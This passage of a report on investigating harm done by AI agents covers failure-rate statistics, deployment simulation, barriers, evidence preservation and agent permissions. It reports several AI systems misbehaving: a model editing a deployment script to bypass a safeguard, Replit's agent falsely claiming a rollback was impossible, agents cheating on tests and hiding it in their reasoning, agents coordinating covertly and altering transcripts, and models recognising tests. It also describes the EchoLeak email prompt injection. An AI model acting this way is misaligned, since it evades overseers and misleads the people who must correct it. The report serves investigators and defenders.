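The same formula also gives an upper bound on *p* after *n* clean runs. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean runs still allow a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or 100 failures a day at 100,000 runs a day, though the true rate may well be zero.

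In tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the model redo the last part of 54,218 internal coding tasks in a simulation, while an automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks, about 1 in 1,600, at level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged none at level 4, where the misbehaviour is part of a broader plan. By the 3/*n* rule, level 4 could still occur in up to 1 task in 18,000, even if the monitor missed nothing. If it caught only half of such cases, the bound would double to 1 in 9,000.

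An investigator should always ask what *n* counts. The software firm in the ticket case says that its agent did thousands of similar jobs without ever searching for a key. Suppose there were 3,000 jobs but the login failed in only 40 of them. Only those 40 could have shown what the agent does after a failed login, and finding no searches in 40 cases is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%. Repeated runs can also make *n* overstate the evidence. A developer that runs 30 tasks 100 times each has 3,000 results, but if the outcome depends mainly on the task, they provide little more evidence than 30 results would.

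### When tests do not resemble use

Both formulas assume that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the agent. They seldom are, partly because testers have good reasons to keep a new agent away from real systems. The bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and that the method caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But any tool that would change something returns a made-up reply, so the tests never show what the agent's actions would do to stored data, which is what someone investigating a deleted database most needs to know.

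The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the failure rate in testing will be lower than in real use, and more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

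Use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more over the months a model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during that time. The assumption fails completely for attackers, because they don't pick requests at random. If one request in 10,000 makes an agent misbehave, an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

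### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers were having this argument long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to test software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. Their example was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

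Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

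Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its target, and that the targets are often at or beyond the limits of the field. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

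Engineers kept testing despite these limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software in the most critical category. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. A developer that justifies running few tests by saying that proof is impossible therefore has little support from the field where that argument began.

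Agents are also easier to test than the aircraft figures suggest, because few people demand a failure rate as low as one in a billion from a coding agent. A developer that wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean runs, which may be expensive but does not take centuries. Butler and Finelli noted that even their extreme target would need only 16 days of testing if a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. A deployer that uses an agent for one monthly clean-up is in a somewhat similar position, because it can rehearse the job on a copy of its data far more often than it will do the job for real. A developer whose customers start 100,000 runs a day does not have this advantage.

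### Looking where the failures are

Testers cannot try every situation, but they can choose which ones to try. Suppose, with invented figures, that the login fails in 1 job out of 500, and that the agent searches for another key in 1 out of 20 of those cases. The search then happens in 1 job out of 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary tests would probably miss it. A tester who breaks the login on purpose has a 99% chance of seeing it within 100 runs. The software firm could have run this test without knowing about the forgotten script, because it only had to foresee an ordinary problem, a failed login.

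Harm often depends on several conditions at once, and testers can systematically cover combinations of conditions too. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published figures on how many conditions it took to trigger real software failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, a single condition triggered between 29% and 68% of the failures, and three or fewer conditions triggered between 89% and 99%. None of the failures needed more than six.

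If faults seldom need more than three conditions, testers can cover every combination of three conditions instead of every combination of all of them. Ten settings that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. Thirteen tests can cover every combination of any three settings, because each test includes one combination from each of the 120 possible groups of three. For the software firm, the settings might include whether the login works, whether a stray key lies within reach, and whether that key opens a live system. The accident needed all three conditions, so one of the 13 tests would have recreated it.

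The method works less well for agents. The NIST figures come from conventional software, which usually fails every time the triggering conditions are present, whereas an agent may misbehave in only 1 run out of 20 under identical conditions. Testers would need to run each test about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing such a behaviour, or 780 runs in all, which is still feasible. The more serious weakness is that somebody has to think of the settings to test, so no test will include a stray key unless somebody lists it as a possibility.

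### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Near misses, which pass-or-fail records leave out, can be used to make forecasts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each question, even when it had not done so. They could estimate this by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

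Most of these probabilities are tiny, and most of the risk comes from a few questions. The researchers therefore studied how the highest probability grows with the number of questions. They converted each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. The highest score among *n* questions should be about where the share falls to 1/*n*, so a test with 1,000 questions can be used to forecast the highest probability among 100,000.

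When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough for a decision. The backup in the earlier cost example was worth buying if the yearly chance of losing the data exceeded 0.4%, so a forecast of 10% would justify it even if it were ten times too high. The method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same source, and its results depend heavily on which ten test questions happen to score highest. It also suits single answers better than long jobs with tools, where measuring even one probability means repeating the whole job many times.

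*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a different method, in which testers alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version that produces harmful answers more often. They collect answers from that version, then correct for how much more likely it is than the original to give them. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer in 1 case out of 10, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers would need perhaps a few dozen answers to learn this, while ordinary sampling would take tens of thousands.

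These methods make it harder for a large developer to argue that a behaviour was too rare to find. But they are recent and require expertise, and the second also requires access to the model's internals, so a small firm that builds agents on somebody else's model could not have used it.

### Rerunning real conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation tests a new model on real conversations, so testers don't have to invent questions. Williams and colleagues took past conversations between users and an older OpenAI model, removed the older model's last reply, and had a new model write that reply instead. An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies forecasts how often the new model will misbehave after release, and OpenAI can check the forecast by grading real conversations with the new model in the same way. The study used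 about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's older tests with deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the team fixed before looking at the results, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one. It did do better where behaviour had changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

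OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 times for disallowed chat content, such as harassment. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, a model already in use, and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. The same comparison gave 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in chat, such as misreporting finished work. Both figures measure how closely the simulation reproduces known behaviour. They are not forecast errors, so an investigator cannot use them to judge how well anyone could have predicted that an agent would delete a database.

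When someone has been harmed, the largest errors matter more than the median. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and the forecast for that behaviour was 21 times too low. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the detection formula, a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a simulation of one million conversations.

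Agents are harder to simulate than chat because their tools act on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Rebuilding all of those may be impossible, and running an untested model on the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a judging model shown a real and a simulated ending to the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model was given the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to some services.

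That is a strong result, though it comes from OpenAI's own staff using a coding agent on OpenAI's own code. With GPT-6 Astra the share was 42.6%. The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. So the simulation is good, but the model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. The simulation has still produced useful warnings. For example, it showed before release that GPT-5.6 overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-5.5.

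How much blame a company deserves for not running such a simulation depends on the company and the date. OpenAI published the method in June 2026 and has millions of conversations to use. The software firm in the ticket case might have very few records, and would need its customers' permission to reuse them. Outsiders can use public collections of chats. When Williams and colleagues tried this, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data, but they tested it only for chat, not for agents. It would be unreasonable to criticise a small firm for failing to run such a simulation in 2025, but a large developer that has the records and ignores the method in 2027 will be harder to excuse.

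### Blocking outcomes instead of predicting paths

Many kinds of harm can be prevented by means other than testing. Some developers argue that nobody is to blame for an incident because nobody could have tested everything, but that follows only if testing was the only way to prevent the harm.

Engineers who design dangerous systems have long used hazard analysis, which begins with a short list of outcomes that must not happen. In the early 1960s, Bell Laboratories developed a version called fault tree analysis for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes one unwanted event, such as an accidental launch, at the top of a page and works down through the combinations of faults that could cause it. The analyst then looks for points where a single barrier would stop many combinations, including some nobody has thought of.

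For an agent, such a point is often the service that carries out the command. Every sequence of actions that destroys the ticket company's live data through the hosting service ends with a delete command to that service. If the service keeps deleted data for a week, the company can recover the data whether the agent found the key in an old script, guessed it or received it from another agent. The barrier is also much easier to test than the agent. A tester can use the key to delete a copy of the database and check whether the data can be restored, without estimating how often the model might send the command.

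| Unacceptable outcome | Where the paths meet | Possible limit | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data is gone for good | The hosting service's delete command | A week's delay before deletion becomes final | Storage, and slower removal of data that should go |
| The agent spends too much money | The payment service | A daily cap | Large purchases have to wait for a person |
| Customer records leave the company | The connection to the outside network | A short list of permitted destinations | The agent loses most of the web |
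| A message misleads a customer | No single point, because the harm lies in the wording | Review by a person or another model | Delay, and the reviewer will miss some |

A barrier is also software, and it can fail. Multiplying the agent's error rate by the barrier's failure rate gives the chance of a loss only if the two failures are independent. For example, if the agent tries to delete live data once in 10,000 runs and the barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts, independence would mean one loss in 10 million runs. Butler and Finelli doubted a similar assumption about backup programs written by separate teams, and argued that nobody could confirm it by experiment at the reliability they needed. Independence is also doubtful for agents because a blocked agent may look for a way around the barrier. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to put unreviewed code into live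 use, but a safeguard allowed only code from the main branch. The model edited the deployment script to add an exception and tried again. The barrier therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, because a limit that the agent can rewrite offers little more protection than an instruction.

Developers have two good replies to the argument from outcomes. One is that limits make an agent less useful, sometimes for people who were never going to cause harm. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. It admits that they also get in the way of harmless users, who can easily retry on a less capable model. That much interference may be justified to prevent serious attacks, but it would be absurd for an agent that sorts holiday photographs. As with any other precaution, the loss of usefulness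 has to be weighed against the harm the limit is expected to prevent. By that test, a delay before deletion is likely to be justified, but cutting a research agent off from the web probably is not.

The other reply is that when an agent works in an open environment, nobody can list every harmful outcome, or block every one on the list. An agent that writes to strangers can offend, mislead or defame them in many ways, and it can use the same commands to send a harmful email as a useful one. Sometimes the harmful action is the one the agent is there to perform. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses agents that repair computer systems without waiting for an engineer. They need permission to change live systems, and a change that fixes one fault may make another much worse. Hochstein expects more capable models to be harder to reason about, because their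 behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human.

This second reply is strongest for harm that consists of words or judgements, and for jobs in which the agent must have dangerous powers. It is weak for deleted databases and unauthorised payments, which engineers recognised as risks long before agents existed. Even with Hochstein's repair agents, a company can set a limit that doesn't depend on predicting the failure. In the incident Hochstein fears, the agents keep trying repairs that fail while engineers struggle to regain control. Nobody can say in advance which repairs those will be, but the company can give its engineers a switch that cuts off the agents' access, and test it beforehand.

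## Preserving the record and checking that it is true

Cutting off an agent's access stops the damage, but the quickest way to do it can destroy evidence. In *When the agent has already acted*, the law firm Bristows warns that an agent's working memory may exist only while its program runs, so killing the program may erase the record of what the agent was trying to do. Bristows advises companies to set up in advance a stop mechanism that copies the agent's state before halting anything.

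Without such a mechanism, the ticket company can still revoke the key through the hosting company, which stops the deletions and leaves the agent's memory intact. If the deletions have already ended, the engineers should save the settings that show what the key gave access to before revoking it, because a service may discard those settings along with the key. In either case, they should pause the program, without closing it, as soon as they have revoked the key, because an agent that responded to one failed login by looking for another key may do so again. Typing "stop" into the conversation is not enough, because the agent may ignore it.

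### What to collect, and in what order

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) adapt that rule to AI by ranking nine layers of evidence. The first is the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite. The last is the training data and the record of how the developer used it. They concede that recovering the chip memory is largely aspirational. In practice, the most urgent evidence to collect is usually the context window, which is all the text available to the model at a given step, including its instructions, the user's request and any documents it had retrieved. Unless somebody logged that text, it usually disappears when the request ends.

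Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence by type instead, into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. The checklist below uses their categories but follows the order an investigator should normally collect the evidence in.

| What to save | Category | Question it answers | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running state: context window, agent's memory, open sessions, credentials in use | Activity logs, tool information | What did the agent have before it, and what could it open at that moment? | Whoever runs the agent |
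| 2. Logs that expire soon: prompts, replies, written reasoning, tool calls, approvals | Activity logs | What happened at each step, and did a person approve it? | Developer, deployer |
| 3. Exact model version and settings | System documentation and access | Which model did this, and can anyone run it again? | The model's developer |
| 4. System prompt (the standing instructions), harness code, guardrail settings | Activity logs, system documentation and access | Which limits existed, and did they depend on the model's compliance? | The agent's developer, deployer |
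| 5. Tool records: commands received, replies, errors, state before and after | Tool information | What did the agent change, and how did it get in? | Tool provider |
| 6. Test reports, change logs, support tickets | System documentation and access | What did each party know, and what had changed recently? | Developer, deployer |

These steps are in order for one person working alone. If several people are available, one should write to the other companies in the first hour, because the hosting company's logs may expire sooner than the ticket company's own. Lawyers normally send a legal hold, an order to preserve documents, but Bristows notes that companies design these around named employees and their mailboxes, so the holds rarely cover an agent's memory. The letter should therefore list the six items.

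The agent's memory matters because the cause may lie in an earlier job. An agent that saves notes for itself could have recorded the location of a key weeks before using the key. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a record of everything the agent read from its memory or wrote to it. They also separate what the design allowed from what happened, for both tools and autonomy. The ticket company's settings might require approval for every deletion, but that proves little if an engineer had switched approvals off that morning.

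Logs should also show whose identity the agent used. If the agent deleted data through an employee's account, the hosting company's log will show that employee's name beside the delete command, and a hasty investigator could blame the employee for a command they did not issue. When one agent passes work to another, the investigator needs a record of every handoff back to the person who gave the original task.

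The record needs more than the model's product name, because a provider may update or retire a model without telling anyone, and then the system that caused the harm no longer exists in that form. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it. No such standard exists yet, but the ticket company can save the version identifier returned with each reply and ask the developer to keep that version available. It can also save settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Even identical settings may not reproduce the behaviour. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed where the service allowed it, but warn that this does not guarantee the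 same output from a model that somebody else hosts.

Engineers should fix the harness promptly, but only after saving a copy of the old code, which may contain the explanation for the incident. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because the harness does not show it all the error messages. In the ticket case, suppose the hosting service had replied to an earlier command with a warning that the key belonged to the live system, but the model never received the warning because the harness cut off replies after 500 characters. The software firm would then seem much more at fault.

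Tool records are the hardest to obtain because they belong to a company that may have no duty to the victim beyond its contract. Bristows recommends negotiating in advance for rights to audits and evidence preservation that a customer can use during an incident. An investigator should ask what the agent did and also how it got access, such as whether the tool was open to anyone, the user or developer supplied credentials, or the agent created its own account. Ordinary logs may not record this. An agent that works through a web browser may leave only screenshots, which may not show whether the agent or the user had accepted a website's terms in an earlier session.

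Test reports and change logs last longest, but companies revise them. The investigator should ask for the version in force on the day of the incident and find archived copies of public pages. The record should also include near misses. Bristows says that cases where a guardrail stopped an agent in time are some of the best evidence a company will get about where its limits lie.

Whoever copies a file should immediately compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. If the hash still matches a year later, the copy has not been altered, though the original file may already have been inaccurate when it was copied.

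Even a careful victim will have only part of the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose agent begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm holds the prompts, logs and retrieved documents, and can show that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. Only the model's provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training data. A regulator that sees only the agent's outputs can show that the harm was systematic, but cannot tell which of the possible causes was responsible. By the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model. Like the firm, the ticket company can probably establish what the agent did, but not whether something in the model's training made a search for keys likely.

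### How long the logs last

According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. These periods change over time and differ between contracts, so an investigator should ask which one applied to the customer at the time of the incident. If the ticket company suspects a disgruntled employee for five weeks before anyone considers the agent, the provider will already have deleted a log it keeps for 30 days.

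Zero retention is a reasonable choice for a hospital or law firm that does not want its records on another company's servers, but a deployer that chooses it should keep its own logs so that it can show what its agent did. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage from the start for riskier uses, such as agents with access to bank accounts. Full logs take up space and contain personal data, and a thief who steals them may learn more than from the original incident. A company can reduce some of that risk by publishing a redacted account and keeping the complete log for investigators.

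European law does not yet require such logs. *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, will require providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 will put a similar duty on deployers.

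All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were missing and national authorities had been appointed late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as under development.

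The Act's duty to report serious incidents was not postponed. Bristows gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Pustozerova and colleagues say the duty applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so it is unclear how much the duty requires until those rules take effect.

Even in 2028 the ticket company may get little help from these articles. A coding agent that tidies a ticket database is probably not high-risk. For systems that are, Article 12 mostly lists purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Pustozerova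 and colleagues point out that the Act names no fields for tool calls, writes to memory or tasks passed between agents. They add that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. Investigators should treat the Act's requirements as a minimum, and a careful company will log more than they require.

### EchoLeak and the limits of public facts

Researchers reported EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that an email with hidden instructions could exploit, and Microsoft fixed it. Public advisories describe what an attacker could have done. Ezell and colleagues used EchoLeak to test how much an outsider can learn from public information.

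An outsider can establish that an attacker could put instructions into an inbox that Copilot could read. Copilot's harness did not filter out the email or block the reply that carried the data away. But the model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. If it mistook the text for a request, the harness might need to mark more clearly which text comes from outsiders. If it knew the text was malicious, clearer marking would achieve little, and Microsoft would have to change the model or stop it from sending data out. The prompts, intermediate steps and written reasoning could help to determine which happened, but none of these is public.

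The public also doesn't know in detail how Copilot's defences worked, or which kinds of email would get past them. This is the more important gap for judging negligence. Researchers had described attacks through hidden instructions by 2023, so Microsoft could hardly call this kind of harm unforeseeable, but that doesn't settle whether its precautions were reasonable. A filter would be a respectable effort if it stopped every published version of the attack and failed only against a new one, but not if it failed against a two-year-old example. The system documentation and the change log of the defences would show which of these happened, and whether the repair dealt with the cause or only blocked the researchers' own email.

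The public facts don't show whether EchoLeak resulted from negligence or was a flaw that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. Incident databases that rely on news reports and voluntary submissions usually can't settle this question for other incidents either, because companies seldom volunteer their prompts and logs.

### Which records to believe

Once the evidence is preserved, an investigator has to decide how much to trust each piece. The most reliable records come from systems the agent could not write to. An agent's effective permissions may include write access to its own logs, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter those logs to hide what it did. They recommend storage that resists tampering or at least reveals it.

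| Record, from most to least reliable | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider's log, outside the agent's reach | Which command arrived, when, and with which key | Does not show why, or who else had the key |
| Harness log, stored outside the agent's reach | What the model received and what it proposed | May have gaps after a crash or restart |
| Files and logs in the agent's own workspace | Leads to check elsewhere | The agent could have changed them |
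| Reasoning that the model wrote during the run | What the model wrote about risks and plans before it acted | May leave out or misstate the real cause |
| The agent's explanation afterwards | Claims to check against other records | May be invented |

The ranking is based only on the agent's influence, not on whether people are honest. The hosting company has a reputation to protect, and the value of its log depends on whether its staff are willing to hand over all of it. An early copy with a hash helps, as does a second record of the same event held by someone else.

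An agent's later account of an incident deserves the least weight as evidence, though newspapers often quote it first. After Replit's agent deleted the live database in July 2025, it told its user that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and Bristows cites it as a warning. If the user had believed the agent and stopped trying, the loss could have become permanent.

A language model answers a question about its own past as it answers any other, by producing text that fits what is in its context window. It has no separate memory of the calculation that led to the earlier action. If part of the log has dropped out of the context, the model may fill the gap with something plausible. The wording of the question also affects the answer. An agent asked why it ignored the freeze will probably accept that it did, even if the harness never passed the freeze on to it.

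An agent's confession needs checking as much as its denial does. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote afterwards, "I violated every principle I was given". This does not establish which principles the agent had been given or whether any of them influenced what it did, though the same words from a human employee would be damning. Investigators can look up the principles in the saved system prompt. They can also pick out the claims in the confession that they can check, such as the name of a file or the time of a command, and ignore the rest.

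### Reasoning written during the run

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Bristows considers a justification written at the time of the action more reliable than one reconstructed afterwards, but not proof of what drove the behaviour. It can still be very useful. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass.

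Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that models' written reasoning leaves out things that demonstrably changed their answers, such as a hint in the question. Training can make this worse. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it sometimes learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing down the steps, so a step missing from the written reasoning is weaker evidence than it once was that the model didn't take it.

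A statement in the agent's reasoning is therefore better evidence than the absence of one. Suppose the ticket company's agent wrote "this key may also open the live system" just before it sent the delete command. That would be strong evidence that the information needed to recognise the danger was available during the run, and that a monitor reading the text could have stopped the command. If the reasoning never mentions the live system, the software firm cannot conclude that the danger was undetectable, because the model may have used the information without writing it down. Investigators should also ask for the original reasoning text, since some developers show customers only a summary.

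### Checking one record against another

The hosting company has a list of every command it received with the ticket company's key, and the software firm has a log of the commands its agent sent. An investigator can look for each command from the hosting company's list in the agent's log. If a command appears only in the hosting company's list, either the agent's log is incomplete or somebody else used the key.

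The clocks that timestamp the records also have to agree. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a clock that is 40 seconds wrong could make the damage appear to come before the action that caused it. If two records contain the same failed login, the investigator can measure the difference between their clocks and correct for it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to do much the same on a larger scale for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using the records of the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in. In that incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated through a shared message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the written reasoning,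 and about 1.2 million message board entries. Many entries were fragments of files, and around 63,000 were individual messages.

The investigators first had to find out whether the transcripts were a fair selection. OpenAI had collected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, which would tend to pick out the agents that did the most harm. It later supplied 1,196, including some of the same ones, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. To see how many agents were still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

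Most of the transcripts lacked small parts, however, often because an agent's working environment had been reset, so the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 messages can't support a much more precise estimate. Even if they had traced all 100, the 3/*n* rule means that up to about 3% of messages could have come from agents whose transcripts they lacked. The test also cannot detect communication that never passed through the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on the internal software store where the agents had set it up, and Wijk and colleagues found signs of a small amount of traffic elsewhere.

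Another problem was that the transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators developed a method to estimate those times and warn that small errors may remain. The estimates are good enough to show that activity on the board peaked on a certain day, but they would be risky evidence of which agent acted first when two acted seconds apart.

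The agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes.

### When AI reads the evidence

Nobody could have read all of this in the six days that Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The researchers had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could by hand but had to rely heavily on the agents' conclusions.

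The agents made errors and poor judgments that the investigators took some time to notice. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries may have been too charitable. And GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have detected one. They believe a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. Hugging Face had also needed AI to piece together roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to Bristows, so investigators of large incidents will seldom be able to do without it.

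Yun and colleagues identified an error that ordinary checking would miss. They took 64 saved runs of agents that worked for customers of a simulated bank, and asked AI models to reconstruct where certain values had come from. In one run, the agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3" as the number's source. The account number appears in the bill, but only a table linking "in-3" to the bill can prove that the agent cited the bill, and the researchers sometimes withheld that table.

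Without the table, the correct answer was that the evidence did not settle the matter. Anthropic's Sonnet model still named a source in 26 of 28 such cases. It was right in 22 of those 26, so an examiner who compared its answers with the full record would have given it a good mark. The model had found every place where the values appeared in all 64 cases, which shows that it could read the records accurately and still report a guess as a finding. When the researchers supplied the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

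For the ticket company, this means saving both the records and the identifiers that connect them. If it uses an AI model to read the logs, it should require the model to cite a specific entry that a person can open for every finding. It can also test the model beforehand on a few questions whose answers it has removed from the file. A model that answers those questions confidently will probably do the same where information is really missing.

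## Whether the agent's permissions made the harm possible

The settings saved with an agent's logs show what the agent could have done, and they often settle more of the dispute than the record of what it did. If the ticket company's agent could read a working key to the live data, and nothing would have stopped it from using that key, the software firm may still call the agent's choice surprising, but nobody can claim that the agent had no way to access the data.

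### From the task to the damage

An investigator starts by listing every credential, tool and network connection the agent could reach on the day of the incident. The list has to include credentials the agent could have found as well as those it was given, so the investigator searches the folders the agent could search and checks whether an employee had left a browser logged in. General-purpose tools need the most care. Many coding agents can use a shell, the text window through which programmers control a computer. An agent with a shell can do almost anything its user could do by typing, even if the shell is one of only a few approved tools.

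The ticket company's list might begin like this:

| Within the agent's reach | Intended use | What it allowed | Did the clean-up need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login for the test system | Deleting old test records | Reading, changing and deleting test data | Yes |
| Key in the forgotten script | Copying a nightly sales report | Reading and deleting test and live data | No |
| Shell | Running the agent's own code | Any command the programmer could type | Partly |
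| Open internet connection | Downloading software | Contact with any service, including the hosting company's | Only a few addresses |

The third column lists the agent's effective permissions. The investigator has to check these, because a key's name usually reflects its intended use and may not match the access it grants. The safest check is to try the key on a dummy database. But companies often change their services after an accident, so the investigator also needs to find out which access rules applied at the time of the accident.

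An agent can also use its access to gain more. If it can read an employee's email, it can request a password reset for another service and find the link in the inbox. The investigator therefore adds whatever each item on the list unlocks, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add. The agent's excess access is everything on the final list that it didn't need for the task. For the ticket company, that includes the power to delete live data.

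The next step is to map the routes from the task to the damage, starting with the shortest. After the failed login, the ticket company's agent needed only three steps: search the folders, read the script and send the delete command. Routes the agent did not take also matter. If an employee's browser was also logged in to the hosting service, removing the script would have left a second route open, so it would be a mistake to blame the accident on one forgotten file.

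Beside each irreversible step on the drawing, the investigator notes what could have stopped it other than the model's own judgement. In the ticket case, the only such step is the deletion, and nothing else could have stopped it. The investigator then compares the drawing with what the task needed and with published good practice at the time. The ticket case is easy to judge because clearing out test records never required permission to delete live data, but cases where the job needs dangerous access are harder.

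### Limits that are only text

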